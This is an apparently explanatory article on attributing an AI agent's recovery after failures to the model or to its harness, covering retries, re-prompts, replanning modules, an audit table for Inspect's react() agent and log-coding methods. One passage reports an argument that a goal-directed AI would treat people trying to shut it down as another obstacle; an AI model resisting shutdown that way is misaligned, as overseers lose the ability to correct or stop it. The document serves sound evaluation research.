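# Telling a model's own replanning from retries and persistence supplied by its agent harness

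## What it means to credit a new plan to the model

An AI agent is a language model working inside an ordinary computer program, called the harness or scaffold. The model reads and writes text, and it uses some of that text to request actions, such as opening a file, running a command or refunding a customer. The harness carries out these requests and returns the results. Much of an agent's work is getting past things that go wrong.

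When an agent finds a way around an obstacle, sometimes the model deserves the credit. Some of the credit belongs to the harness if it repeated the failed step, asked for a new plan, or kept the run going after the model had stopped. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the general point in a 2026 engineering post that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. Separating their contributions takes an experiment, and the experimenter first has to define what counts as a contribution from each.

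### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines instructions, a list of tools and the user's request into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model either writes a final answer or requests a tool call. For a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call, which Codex treats as the end of the turn. The model carries nothing over from one query to the next, so it can only take into account information about an earlier failure that is in the text the harness sends.

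Suppose a user asks an agent to raise a web service's time limit from 30 seconds to 60. The model requests an edit to the settings file, but the harness blocks it and returns the message "edit denied, path outside the permitted folder". That message is a failure signal, meaning anything returned to the model that shows a step did not work. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the developer's code can refuse a tool call and attach a reason. Claude sees the reason and "may adjust its approach".

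Several things can happen next.

- A *retry* sends the same edit again with no material change.
- A *local repair* corrects the failing step and leaves the plan as it was. Perhaps the path had the wrong folder in it; the agent fixes the path and edits the file as intended.
- A *replan* changes the means, the order or the subgoal in response to what the failure showed. The file really does lie outside the folder, so the agent leaves it alone and starts the service with a launch option that overrides the file.

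*Persistence* is continued work on the task after a failure, by any of these routes. An agent that reports the denial to the user and stops has not persisted, but this may well be the better choice, since somebody may have restricted the folder for a reason. "Replan" describes what happened and does not imply that the agent acted well.

### The same actions from different sources

A log might show the edit denied, the same edit denied again, and then the service restarted successfully with the launch option. Quite different runs could have produced this log.

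The harness might contain code that repeats every failed call once and, after a second failure, inserts a request for another approach. In that case, the retry involved no new output from the model, and the model wrote the new plan in response to a direct request. The harness might instead have no such code, but the prompt may have included a completion instruction from the start, telling the agent to continue until the task is done. Another possibility is that the model wrote after the second denial that it could not change the file, and the harness detected no tool call in the reply and sent a re-prompt, an automatic message telling it to continue. The model might also have retried and made a new plan without any of this help.

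Someone who sees only the tool calls cannot tell these runs apart. A full log helps distinguish some of them, because it would contain the re-prompt. But it can't show at which step the completion instruction made the difference, because that instruction is present in every query. Within a single run, the retry can also come from the harness and the replan from the model, so it makes sense to assign credit step by step rather than to the run as a whole.

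### Agent = H[M]

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, give a compact notation for this. They write the agent as H[M], a model M inside a harness H. At step *t* the environment emits a raw signal *x*ₜ. The harness turns it into an observation *o*ₜ, then builds a context *c*ₜ out of the task goal, the observations so far and its own stored memory. Only at that point does the model come in:

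*y*ₜ ~ M(· | *c*ₜ)

The output *y*ₜ is a random draw from the model's distribution over possible texts, given that context. It is only a proposal, separate from the action *a*ₜ that reaches the environment. One call to the model may lead to no action, one action or several.

Zhang and colleagues divide the harness into six interfaces. A retry or a new plan can enter at any of them, as the denied edit shows.

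| Interface | What it does | What it could add after the denied edit |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Turns raw feedback into an observation | A hint in the error message, such as "use the launch option" |
| Context | Selects and formats instructions, history, tool descriptions and memory | A completion instruction |
| Control | Coordinates generation, retries, recovery, delegation and stopping | An automatic retry, a re-prompt or a request for a new plan |
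| Act | Maps the model's proposals to operations | A corrected path, put in before the edit runs |
| Update | Stores memory and artifacts | A saved note that the launch option worked last time |
| Govern | Enforces permissions, budgets, validation and handoff | The denial itself, or a check that rejects an unfinished result |

Anthropic's toolkit lets the developer's code approve a tool call and replace its input at the same time, so a corrected path that looks like the model's own local repair may come from a few lines of code written in advance.

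### Attribution as a counterfactual question

Crediting a new plan to the model means claiming that the model would have changed course in the same situation without the support, which is whichever part of the harness or prompt is suspected of causing the change. This is a claim about a run that did not take place.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, ask for this kind of evidence when someone blames an agent's behaviour on its history. They want the experimenter to restore the agent's earlier state, continue the same agent from there, and change only what the explanation names. They study what the agent has seen rather than what the harness does for it, but their reason applies to both. A person or a model reading a finished transcript can see that two things occurred together, but not whether one caused the other.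 Few researchers run this test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders review 41 papers on agent failure; one coder found a single paper that restored a working state mid-run and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

Suppose an experimenter restores the moment after the denial and continues 100 times with the completion instruction in the prompt and 100 times without it. The agent replans in 80 runs with the instruction and in 60 without. In this situation, then, the model replans 60% of the time unaided, and the instruction adds 20 percentage points. Even if these rates are measured precisely, they don't establish whether the model or the instruction deserves credit for the new plan in a particular run. Among the 80 runs that replanned with the instruction, at least 20 needed it (80 minus 60), and at most 40 did, because only 40 runs in 100 go without a new plan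 when the instruction is missing. For any one of the 80, the chance that the model would have replanned anyway is therefore between 50% and 75%.

Holding "this situation" fixed is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tools failed at random, with a fixed script in place of a model. The snapshots were identical byte for byte, but none had recorded the position of the random number stream. As a result, the restored run departed from the live one in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, so comparing them only with each other would have missed the fault.

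Restarting an agent can also help it even if nothing else changes. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests diagnoses of failed runs by replaying the run with a correction, and it stresses the need for a paired placebo. Without one, the diagnosis gets credit for the agent's own tendency to recover on a second try.

### Why there is no behaviour without a harness

The model's output is a draw from M(· | *c*ₜ), and the harness builds the context *c*ₜ. Without a context there is nothing to draw from, and without the program that runs the edit and returns the denial, the model has no failure to respond to. The model's own replanning therefore can't be defined as what it does with no harness.

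Every claim about the model therefore needs a reference point, a minimal harness that the experimenter writes down. For the denied edit, a reasonable one would run each proposed call exactly once, return the error word for word, keep the whole history in the context, allow a fixed number of steps, and accept a plain statement that the task cannot be done. It would have no automatic retries, completion instruction or re-prompts. The claim would then be that, under this harness, the model replans after a denied edit in a given share of runs. Other researchers can see which harness the claim depends on, even if they would have chosen a different one.

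Feedback is not always easy to separate from help. The message "Edit denied" only reports a failure, but "Edit denied, use the launch option" also supplies the new plan, so a model that follows it has mostly shown that it can understand the message, not that it can replan. Nor is any harness neutral between models. On 45 software-repair tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview had a higher completion rate than MiniMax M3 under the Codex CLI harness (36.1% to 30.6%), while MiniMax M3 had the higher rate under the OpenCode harness (62.8% to 32.2%). These results don't measure replanning, but because the ranking reversed with the harness, they give little reason to expect replanning rates to stay the same across harnesses.

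Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that error recovery is a property of the harness and not of the model, because the model can correct itself only with feedback that the harness constructs. The premise is right, but the conclusion is too strong. The harness determines what feedback the model sees, but not what the model writes next. If two models receive the same "edit denied" message, one may repeat the edit while the other uses the launch option. Their own breakdown of benchmark scores allows for this, since it has separate terms for the model, the harness, and the interaction, which is the amount by which the effect of one depends on the other.

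### From getting round obstacles to having goals

The source of a new plan matters because people draw conclusions from an agent's replanning, and this kind of inference is old. James (1918), in *The Principles of Psychology*, finished in 1890, compared iron filings with Romeo. If a card covers a magnet's poles, the filings press against the card forever, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he soon climbs it or finds another way to her. The filings follow a fixed path whether or not it gets them to the magnet, while Romeo keeps the same end and changes his path to reach it. James took the choice of means to an end as his criterion for the presence of mind.

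He also retold an experiment that bears on attribution. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes the acid off with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes took this as a sign of purpose in the spinal cord. Whether or not they were right, removing the head ruled out the brain as the source of the new movement.

More recent philosophy of biology has a standard case where the inference fails. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, name two signatures of goal-directed systems: persistence, which for them means returning to a course toward the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity, which means finding such a course from different starting points. A ball in a bowl seems to persist. Push it aside and it rolls back to the bottom every time. Yet the philosopher Ernest Nagel, as they report,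 denied that the ball is goal-directed, because it has no internal parts that respond to one another and correct its course. The bowl does the correcting. An agent whose harness repeats each failed call and re-prompts at each stop is, to that extent, a ball in a bowl. (A failure signal is a different matter. A bacterium needs a chemical gradient to find food, and nobody holds that against the bacterium.)

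Nate Soares argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that an AI which keeps reorienting toward a target despite obstacles "wants" that target in a behaviourist sense, which implies nothing about its inner states. In his view, such an AI would treat people trying to shut it down as another obstacle. An agent getting around a denied edit can therefore end up as evidence about how it would respond to shutdown. If a re-prompt supplied the persistence, the evidence is about the combined system H[M], not about M. That system may still be dangerous, and whoever deploys it should care, but the finding doesn't carry over to the same model in another harness.

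Researchers already apply the obstacle criterion to models directly. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) had models write code for a stated subtask but forced the line to begin with a misleading opening. For example, a model that had to count the words starting with a vowel might have to continue a line that began with the length of a single word. The model could always recover, for instance by multiplying the false start by zero. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B completed the subtask about 97% of the time with a helpful opening, 63% with a misleading one that was easy to incorporate, and 15% with a misleading one that was hard to incorporate. No harness retried the task or encouraged the model, so any adaptation was the model's own. The 15% figure is weak evidence about agents, though, because the models are small by current standards, the experimenters allowed no reasoning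 before the answer, and they judged only the immediate continuation, although the model often picked up the next subtask a line later.

Even variation that comes from the model does not prove that the model has a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that behavioural definitions of goal-directedness are too broad. Under one such definition, a mouse wandering randomly in a grid with no cheese is indistinguishable from a mouse pursuing cheese.

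### When the harness hides the model's ability

An experimenter can also give the model too little credit. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares runs of the same model on the same task under different harnesses. In one task, the model started the image editor GIMP with a script that lacked the closing quit command, which left GIMP waiting for input indefinitely. Under the harness openJiuwen, the shell timed out after 300 seconds and returned control, and the model diagnosed the problem, recovered and completed the task. Under the harness PI, the shell never returned, so the run hung until the deadline and scored zero. The model worked out the recovery itself, but only after the harness's time limit signalled the failure. An experimenter who removes time limits to isolate the model would get the second result and might well read it as an inability to recover.

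Across ten such pairs of runs, *Finding the Right Fit* counts 180 of 192 responses to failure signals as initiated by the model. This is a good reason not to assume that harnesses do most of the recovering. But because the count covers only what initiated each response, it doesn't show how many of the 180 depended on a standing instruction.

A harness can also end a run just as the model is about to act. In the study that introduced the H[M] notation, Zhang and colleagues tested the model Kimi K2.7 on a benchmark of multi-day office work. In 40.5% of its runs under the harness Pi CLI, the model's reasoning included an action it was about to take, but its reply contained no tool call or visible text, and no further response followed. They found no such cases under OpenCode or DeepAgents. In a run like that, a model that had just worked out a way around the denied edit would appear to have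 given up.

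## List everything the harness does when a step fails

Before removing an agent's support, an experimenter has to find it, and much of it comes from default settings that nobody on the team chose. The experimenter therefore audits the harness before the first run of the experiment. This starts with reading the harness code and default prompts, including those of any underlying framework, and listing each place where a failure leads to another call, message or run. The experimenter then plants a few failures in test tasks, runs the tasks, and saves every raw request to the model alongside the transcript that the harness displays.

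### Why a transcript isn't enough

The raw requests matter because the transcript often differs from what the model received. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a good example because the institute documents Inspect's defaults in detail. The defaults given here date from around 31 October 2026, when UK AISI released version 0.3.287, the newest in its *Changelog*.

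Inspect's standard agent, react(), is named after ReAct, a design in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* guide, shortening the conversation in a long run changes only the model's input, and the stored history keeps every message. Someone reading that history could therefore blame the model for ignoring an error message that was no longer in its input.

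An outside agent such as Claude Code can run inside Inspect through an "agent bridge". If an approval rule rejects a tool call there, Inspect tells the model about the rejection and has it generate again, without ever passing the rejected call to the agent, as UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* reference explains. If Inspect had handled the denied edit from the earlier example this way, the agent's own transcript would show only the launch option, as if the model had chosen it from the start.

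Before Inspect 0.3.284 (25 October 2026), an agent that edited a message in place could also change inputs that Inspect had already logged, so saved requests from those versions may not match what the model received.

An easy check is to compare the number of requests with the number of visible model turns. Since version 0.3.277 (6 October 2026), Inspect has logged the provider's identifier for each request, including retried ones. If there are more requests than visible turns, the harness is getting text from the model that those turns don't show. Some of the extra requests will be harmless, such as a call that summarises old messages, but each one needs an explanation.

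### Retries that the model never sees

The lowest layer is the connection to the model provider. When a request fails because of a rate limit or a network fault, the client sends it again. Inspect retries without limit by default, according to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency* page, waiting 3 seconds at first and 25 minutes by the tenth request. The OpenAI and Anthropic client packages each retry twice, independently of Inspect. Strands Agents, another agent toolkit, retries a throttled request five times by default, with waits that double from 4 seconds to 64, according to its *Retry Strategies* documentation.

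In the transcript, all of this looks like one slow step, and nobody would call it persistence by the model. It still belongs in the audit because a retry can create a second generation, as UC San Diego warns users of its AI service. The reply in the transcript may therefore be a second draw from M(· | *c*ₜ). This is harmless if the first request failed for reasons unrelated to what the model wrote.

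A retry does matter if the model's own output triggered it. The react() agent can repeat a request whenever a content filter stops the reply. This option is off by default, but Inspect's more elaborate agent, deepagent(), repeats such requests up to three times. An agent that seems to have accepted a task immediately may have produced three blocked replies first. Readers can look for these replies in the HTTP log, which Inspect can print for a whole run.

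### What happens to a tool error

When a tool fails, the harness determines whether the model receives the error. UK AISI's *Custom Tools* guide says that Inspect, by default, reports five types of error to the model: a timeout, a missing permission, binary output where the tool expected text, output that is too large, and any error the tool's author raises specifically for the model. Any unexpected failure, such as a lost connection to the container, ends the run with an error. The model's chance to recover therefore depends partly on how a programmer classified the failure.

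The tool may also recover by itself. If a command in the sandbox times out, Inspect allows the sandbox to rerun it up to twice before reporting anything. If a rerun succeeds, the model receives one successful result for its one call. Only the sandbox's records would show the extra runs, which can matter if the first run had already changed a file.

Code can adapt between retries. In the agent framework LlamaIndex, a step can look up how many times it has run and what error it last hit, and the documentation suggests using this to widen a search or shorten a timeout. The log would then show a narrow search that failed and a broad one that worked, which looks just like a local repair by a model even though no model was involved in the change.

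In LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, builders lay out an agent as a graph of steps called nodes. A node retries only if the builder has given it a retry policy, according to LangChain's *Fault tolerance* page. In March 2025, a retry policy with default settings allowed three attempts in total, with a half-second wait before the first retry, according to a worked example from LangChain. Once the retries run out, an error handler takes over and receives the details of the failure. Auditors should check whether the node contains the model call, because each retry would then draw a new reply. They should also check whether the error handler contains a fallback route, which would make the agent appear to change its plan when it is following an alternative that a programmer wrote in advance.

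Faults in this layer can pass for traits of a model. Inspect's fixes from October 2026 include several:

- Version 0.3.281 removed a hint about function calling that had made Gemini loop on tool calls when Inspect reached it through a library called LiteLLM.
- Version 0.3.282 stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from repeating tool calls after it had received a result.
- Version 0.3.283 made the Groq and Mistral connections send tool errors to the model, which suggests that at least some errors had not been getting through.
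- Version 0.3.284 began rejecting clicks outside the screen. Earlier versions had clicked at the screen's edge instead, so the harness quietly replaced an impossible action with a possible one.

An experimenter using an older version could have reported in good faith that Gemini keeps retrying where other models move on, so the write-up should include the version number.

### Messages that ask for another try

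Some harnesses respond to an unusable reply by asking for a better one. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces code from an NVIDIA virtual assistant that does this. If the model returns neither a tool call nor usable text, the code adds "Respond with a real output." to the conversation as a user message and calls the model again. If the next reply contains a new idea, the idea will look spontaneous in a display that omits such messages.

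Re-prompts are similar, but the harness sends them even when the model's reply was clear. The default message in react() begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement" and then instructs the model to call submit(), the tool for handing in an answer, if it believes the task is complete. UK AISI has a good reason for this message, since models sometimes announce a tool call and then fail to make it, as Kimi K2.7 did. But the same message also goes to a model that stopped on purpose. If the model writes "I can't change this file", Codex ends the turn, while react() prompts it to continue. Measuring how much such messages change a model's behavior would require a separate experiment.

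Some re-prompts are less obvious. Rasa's *ReAct sub agents*, part of the documentation for a conversational agent platform, describes a model that ends its work by calling a tool named task_completed. If the model calls the tool without also writing a message to the user, Rasa keeps the run open and adds a turn, so the log contains further work after the model declared itself done.

The standing prompt needs the same scrutiny. By default, react() includes a prompt instructing the model to reason before it acts and to describe how its tool calls "fit into your plan", so frequent mentions of plans in a transcript are partly a response to that instruction.

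In a reflection step, the harness prompts the model to explain what went wrong. Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, made the idea well known. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short account of its mistake, and the harness puts this text into the prompt for the next attempt. UK AISI now lists a critique or reflection step among the things that builders might add to a basic agent loop. The model produces the diagnosis itself, but the harness triggers it. The sign of a reflection step is an extra model call between the failure and the next action, usually preceded by a recognisable question.

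### Planner and replanner modules

In some agents the harness has a separate procedure for changing the plan. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) describes one built for 104 tasks on live websites. The model first writes a list of subgoals, such as filtering a shop's results by price. It then carries out each subgoal, under a separate prompt, by clicking and typing. A language model checks whether the page meets the subgoal. If it still doesn't after several rounds, the harness sends a replanning request.

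The replanning request states that the user has "already attempted this task with a previous plan that did not succeed" and then instructs the model: "You need to propose a NEW high-level plan." Before writing the new plan, the model must answer YES or NO to whether the old one is salvageable. It may start over or continue from the last successful action.

So the harness's code triggers a replan based on the checker's verdict, and the model chooses only how much of the old plan to keep and what to put in the new one. A mistaken verdict would trigger a replan even when nothing had failed.

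One round of replanning raised the shares of subgoals completed and tasks solved. Aghzal and colleagues take this as evidence that replanning makes language models more reliable. What the model had seen on the site does seem to have improved its plans, since the new ones were easier to execute even though they resembled human plans less. (For plans in ordinary language, the share of human-written steps with an exact counterpart fell from 60.6% to 56.1%.) But the result concerns how well a model writes a second plan when asked for one. It doesn't show how often the model would have noticed that it needed one.

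The prompt for carrying out subgoals also steers the model after a failure. It includes the line "Your action should not be the same as last step's action" and advice to simplify or reword a search that returns too little. An agent that rewords its search after a poor result is therefore doing what the prompt says. But the agent doesn't always follow the prompt, and Aghzal and colleagues attribute 10.4% of failures to it taking the same action more than three times. Finding an instruction in the prompt identifies a possible cause of a behaviour but doesn't establish that the instruction had any effect.

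In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, a guide to designs that plan first and act afterwards, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) credit recovery to the architecture. They say an agent working step by step can easily get stuck repeating a failed call, while one with a replanning loop can consider the whole plan and try another tool. The loop does trigger the replanning, but the model has to come up with the other tool. They also point out that without such a loop, a plan-first agent keeps to its original plan even when the plan is flawed. The replanning rate under that harness is therefore zero for every model, regardless of its capability.

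Harnesses often bundle planning support with other features. UK AISI describes deepagent() as combining patterns that Claude Code and Codex CLI made popular. Compared with react(), it adds a to-do list tool, a subagent that writes plans, persistent memory, automatic shortening of the history and the three retries after a blocked reply. Switching between the two changes all of these at once, even though the edit is a single word.

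### Restarts and selected attempts

A program outside the agent may also restart the whole agent on the same prompt. Inspect can rerun a task that ended in an error, but UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* page lists no such retries by default. Restate, a runtime that keeps programs going through crashes, by default retries a failed agent until it succeeds, according to its *Retries & Error Handling* guide.

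The final transcript of a restarted run can look like a success on the first try. Inspect keeps the original errors in a field called error_retries, which is worth reading because restarts can also bias the results. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* guide gives the example of a bug that crashes the agent only on certain inputs, so that only those inputs get extra attempts. UK AISI advises comparing the results of retried and unretried tasks.

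Retries also differ in what they carry over from the failed attempt. Version 0.3.287 of Inspect changed these retries to resume from the latest checkpoint (a saved state of the run), so the agent may have a record of its earlier failures that it wouldn't have after a restart. Files left by the first attempt can also pass on information, so the audit should note whether the harness resets the working folder.

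With react(), the experimenter can allow more than one submission within a run, and UK AISI's example for a hacking contest allows three. Inspect scores each answer with the task's own scorer, and if the answer is wrong, it notifies the model and lets it continue. The agent thus learns from the answer key that its first answer was wrong, which no user could have told it. If it then submits a better answer, it appears to have doubted the first one on its own.

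The harness can also draw several replies at one step and keep the best, a method called best-of-*n*. UK AISI shows how to build this into react(), with a second model as the judge. Suppose a model changes course after a failure in 20% of its replies, and the judge always picks a reply that changes course if there is one. With five independent draws, the transcript would show the agent replanning after 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of failures on average, although the model's own rate is 20%. The discarded replies appear only in the raw requests.

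### Summaries that keep or lose the failure

A long run eventually fills the model's context. By default, react() then ends the run. The experimenter can instead have Inspect cut the conversation by roughly 30%, replace old messages with a summary, or remove old tool results. One of UK AISI's examples keeps only three tool uses.

Under that last setting, a denial from four calls ago is gone. If the model proposes the denied edit again, it looks like persistence, but the model's context has no record of the first attempt. A summary can have the opposite effect. If it contains the sentence "The settings file is locked, so use the launch option", the model's next action will look like a new plan, even though that plan was already in the summary the harness had asked for. Recognising either case requires the shortened text that the model received.

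UK AISI warns that truncation may also prevent the harness's limit on the number of messages from ever taking effect, by repeatedly deleting old messages.

### Timeouts, caps and repeat detectors

A timeout on a tool gives the model a chance to respond, as in the GIMP task, while a timeout on the whole run can cut off a recovery halfway.

Time limits may also affect models unequally. Inspect can cap a run's working time, and according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits* page, the client's network retries count toward that time for some providers, including Azure AI and Grok. When the network is unreliable, a model served by one of these providers has less time left to recover.

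Most frameworks also cap the number of turns. Hou and colleagues list max_iterations in LangChain, max_turns in the OpenAI Agents SDK, max_iter in CrewAI and recursion limits in LangGraph. A cap applies regardless of what the agent is doing, while a repeat detector compares recent tool calls and acts when they match. Some detectors end the run, which makes the agent look as if it gave up. Others insert a message such as "you are repeating yourself, try something else", which makes the agent look as if it noticed its own loop. The log shows a stop reason in the first case and an extra message in the second.

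### Loops that nobody meant to write

Reading the code can be hard because a loop may not look like one. Hou and colleagues searched for loops without an effective limit in 6,549 Python projects that use language-model agents. Their tool, IAL-Scan, analyses source code without running it. It extracts facts such as where the code calls a model or a tool, what makes a loop continue, what adds to the history and which limits exist. It joins these into a graph, including connections that a framework makes implicitly, and looks for cycles that can repeatedly call a model or a tool or add to the history. Then it checks whether a limit covers each cycle.

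This produced 340 candidates. A language model filtered out likely false alarms, leaving 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of these by hand, in 47 projects. Retries without a limit were the most common pattern, with 17 cases.

The planner in a project called LiteRAG asks a model for a plan in a loop that runs until the plan is acceptable, with no limit on the number of rounds. If the program can't parse the reply, it discards the error and makes the same call again. It also repeats the call when it rejects a plan. If two replies fail to parse and the third succeeds, the third is just a new sample from the same call. An observer might think the model corrected itself, but it never saw the parsing errors.

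In another case, from a project called bisheng, the loop sits inside the wrapper that connects the agent to the model. Each time the model requests a web search, the wrapper adds the request to the history and calls the model again. The rest of the program treats this as a single model call, so an auditor who read only the main agent loop would miss it.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, but this percentage doesn't measure how many agents retry automatically, because IAL-Scan is designed to discard loops that have a working limit. For attribution, a loop that retries three times is as much of a problem as one that retries forever.

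An audit can directly use Hou and colleagues' test for a limit, which is that the limit has to apply to the loop in question. For example, a cap of ten turns on an agent does not limit a surrounding loop that restarts the agent whenever an evaluator rejects its answer.

Their evidence suggests that leaving the whole job to a coding agent is risky, since Codex with GPT-5.5 found 50 of the 68 confirmed cases. The comparison favors IAL-Scan, which had supplied the list of cases, and Codex had only three minutes per project. Still, a coding agent's list is better used as a first draft and checked against the raw requests from the planted failures.

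### The table to fill in

The entries below are for react() with its default settings. A table for another harness should use the same rows with new entries, and have the version and date above it. Rows marked "none" should stay in so that readers know someone checked.

| Feature | Trigger | Message sent to the model | Limit | Can it be switched off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network retry | Rate limit, server error or network fault | The same request | None | It can be capped with --max-retries; the client packages retry separately |
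| Retry after a blocked reply | Content filter stops the reply | The same request | No retries | Already off |
| Retry inside a tool | Sandbox command times out | None | 2 retries | Yes, with timeout_retry=False |
| Tool-error report | One of five expected errors | The error | None of its own | Yes, if the tool's author makes the error end the run |
| Re-prompt | Reply without a tool call | "Please proceed to the next step…" | None of its own | Yes, with submit=False or a custom function |
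| Reflection step | None | None | None | Not present |
| Replanning request | None | None | None | Not present |
| Scored attempts | Wrong answer submitted | Notice that the answer is wrong | 1 attempt, so no second try | Already off |
| Best-of-*n* | None | None | None | Present only if the experimenter builds it |
| Summary or truncation | Context nearly full | Shortened history | None | Already off; the run ends instead |
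| Restart of the run | Error that ends the run | The original task | No restarts | Already off |
| Time, turn or message cap | Limit reached | None | Set by the experimenter | Yes |
| Repeat detector | None | None | None | None documented |

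## Label who started each step in the logs

The audit lists what the harness can do after a failed step. To find out what it did in a particular run, someone has to read the log and label each response to a failure with its type and its initiator, meaning whoever started it. *Finding the Right Fit*, which ran 22 pairings of model and harness on three benchmarks, uses three initiator labels that suit this job:

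- M, for a step the model took on its own
- P, for a step the model took after a message from the harness
- S, for a step the harness (the "system") performed itself

### How to code a log

The coder begins by marking every failure signal the model received, including failures in tests the model wrote itself. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 tried to enter a code repository's folder, the command failed without printing anything, and the model then built an entire website in the wrong place. The first error message arrived 21 steps later. The failed command doesn't count as a signal the model ignored, because the model received no sign of the failure at the time, though a coder who knows how the run ended may want to mark it as one.

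Next, the coder classifies the response to each signal as a retry, a local repair, a replan, a stop or "other". Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend including an "other" category because it can reveal cases that nobody anticipated.

Coders will probably disagree most about when a retry becomes pointless. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote a rule for this when they coded 536 failed runs for *Repair or Resample?*. Under their rule, an agent is repeating itself only if it takes the same or an equivalent action after it is clear from the log that the current plan can't succeed. One justified retry doesn't count, nor does a retry with new parameters or new evidence. Trying again after a network timeout is therefore not repetition, but a third try after a permission error usually is.

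Distinguishing a local repair from a replan also requires a rule. A workable one is to summarize in one sentence the plan the agent had before the failure. If that sentence still describes what the agent is doing afterwards, the change was a local repair. Otherwise it was a replan, even if the new plan is a bad one. In another run from Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the error "sudo: not found", which means only that the machine lacks sudo, a program for running commands as an administrator. The model misread the error as meaning that it had no permission to create the folder the task required, so it replanned and created one in its home directory instead.

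When a run stops, the coder should also record who ended it and whether the agent had solved the task. Zhang and colleagues found that a run can end normally with the task unsolved, and that a run that ends abnormally can still earn credit.

The coder labels the initiator last, and a script can do much of this using the raw requests from the audit. If harness code performed the step, the label is S. If the harness added any message other than the plain tool result since the model's previous reply, the label is P. Otherwise it is M. The coder should add a note when the tool result contained a hint, such as "use the launch option", or when the harness sent a re-prompt earlier in the run, because the rule doesn't account for either.

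### An invented example

This trace is from the earlier example, in which an agent has to raise a web service's time limit from 30 seconds to 60. A dash marks a step that isn't a response to a failure.

| Step | What happens | Response | Initiator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model requests an edit to the settings file. The permission check blocks it, but the harness doesn't report this yet. | – | – |
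| 2 | The harness's retry code sends the edit again. The check blocks it again, and the model receives "edit denied". | Retry | S |
| 3 | The model requests the same edit and receives the same denial. | Retry | M |
| 4 | The model writes the file's path out in full, tries again and receives another denial. | Local repair | M |
| 5 | The model reports that it can't change the file. Its reply contains no tool call. | Stop | M |
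| 6 | The harness sends "Please continue". The model looks up the service's launch options. | Replan | P |
| 7 | The model restarts the service but misspells the launch option, and an error comes back. | – | – |
| 8 | The model corrects the spelling, and the service starts. | Local repair | M |
| 9 | The model tests the service with a slow request, which fails after 30 seconds. | – | – |
| 10 | The model finds that a proxy in front of the service has its own 30-second limit, and raises it. The test passes. | Replan | M |

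The model started five of the seven responses (71%), but only one of the two replans.

Step 3 is the third identical edit in the log but only the model's first retry, because the harness made the second edit and the model received no information about it. A reader who saw only the actions might conclude that the model was stuck.

The M label on step 10 is correct because only a failed test came immediately before it. But the run would have ended at step 5 without the message at step 6, so it would be wrong to claim that the model solved the task unaided.

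### Whether two coders agree

At least two people should code a sample of the logs independently, without knowing which result the experimenter hopes for. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) advise taking a balanced sample of every category from logs that weren't used to write the rules. Dubois and colleagues point out that the sample should also include stretches where the coding found no failure, since otherwise no one will find the cases it missed.

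The usual measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's κ (kappa):

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of events on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. κ is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Fleiss' κ measures the same thing for three or more coders.

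Published agreement scores suggest that the type of response is hard to code. Luan and colleagues had three people code every run. The coders agreed well on the kind of step where the failure arose (κ = 0.81) but poorly on whether the agent was repeating itself or stalling (κ = 0.37). Luan and colleagues identified this as the main ambiguity in their categories and wrote their rule about retries because of it.

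Coders find it harder to agree when categories are finer and logs are longer. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a κ of 0.87 for ten broad types of action and 0.72 for the finer types within them, though its two coders labelled 20 sentences from research papers, not raw logs. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three coders looked for the step containing the critical error. Their agreement was 0.91 on one benchmark and 0.67 on another with longer runs and more code, and even the lower figure excludes runs on which no two coders chose the same step.

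Zhao and colleagues report higher agreement, from 0.78 to 0.94, for 1,184 failed runs, but both coders started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may explain some of the agreement.

Nearly all initiator labels are M. When one label dominates, κ falls even if the coders rarely disagree. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), two reviewers agreed on 97.4% of their decisions to accept or reject an annotation, but κ was only 0.59 because each accepted about 97% of the annotations.

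Suppose two coders label 192 events. Each gives 180 events an M and 12 something else, and they agree on 6 of the 12. They then agree on 180 events overall, or 94%, but κ is 0.47. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) offers PABAK, which is 2pₒ − 1, as one correction for this effect. In this example PABAK is 0.875. But it would also be 0.875 if the second coder had labelled everything M without opening the logs, because the two would still agree on 180 events, while κ would be 0. Publishing the full table of which coder gave which labels is safest, because readers can then see how well the coders agreed on the rare ones.

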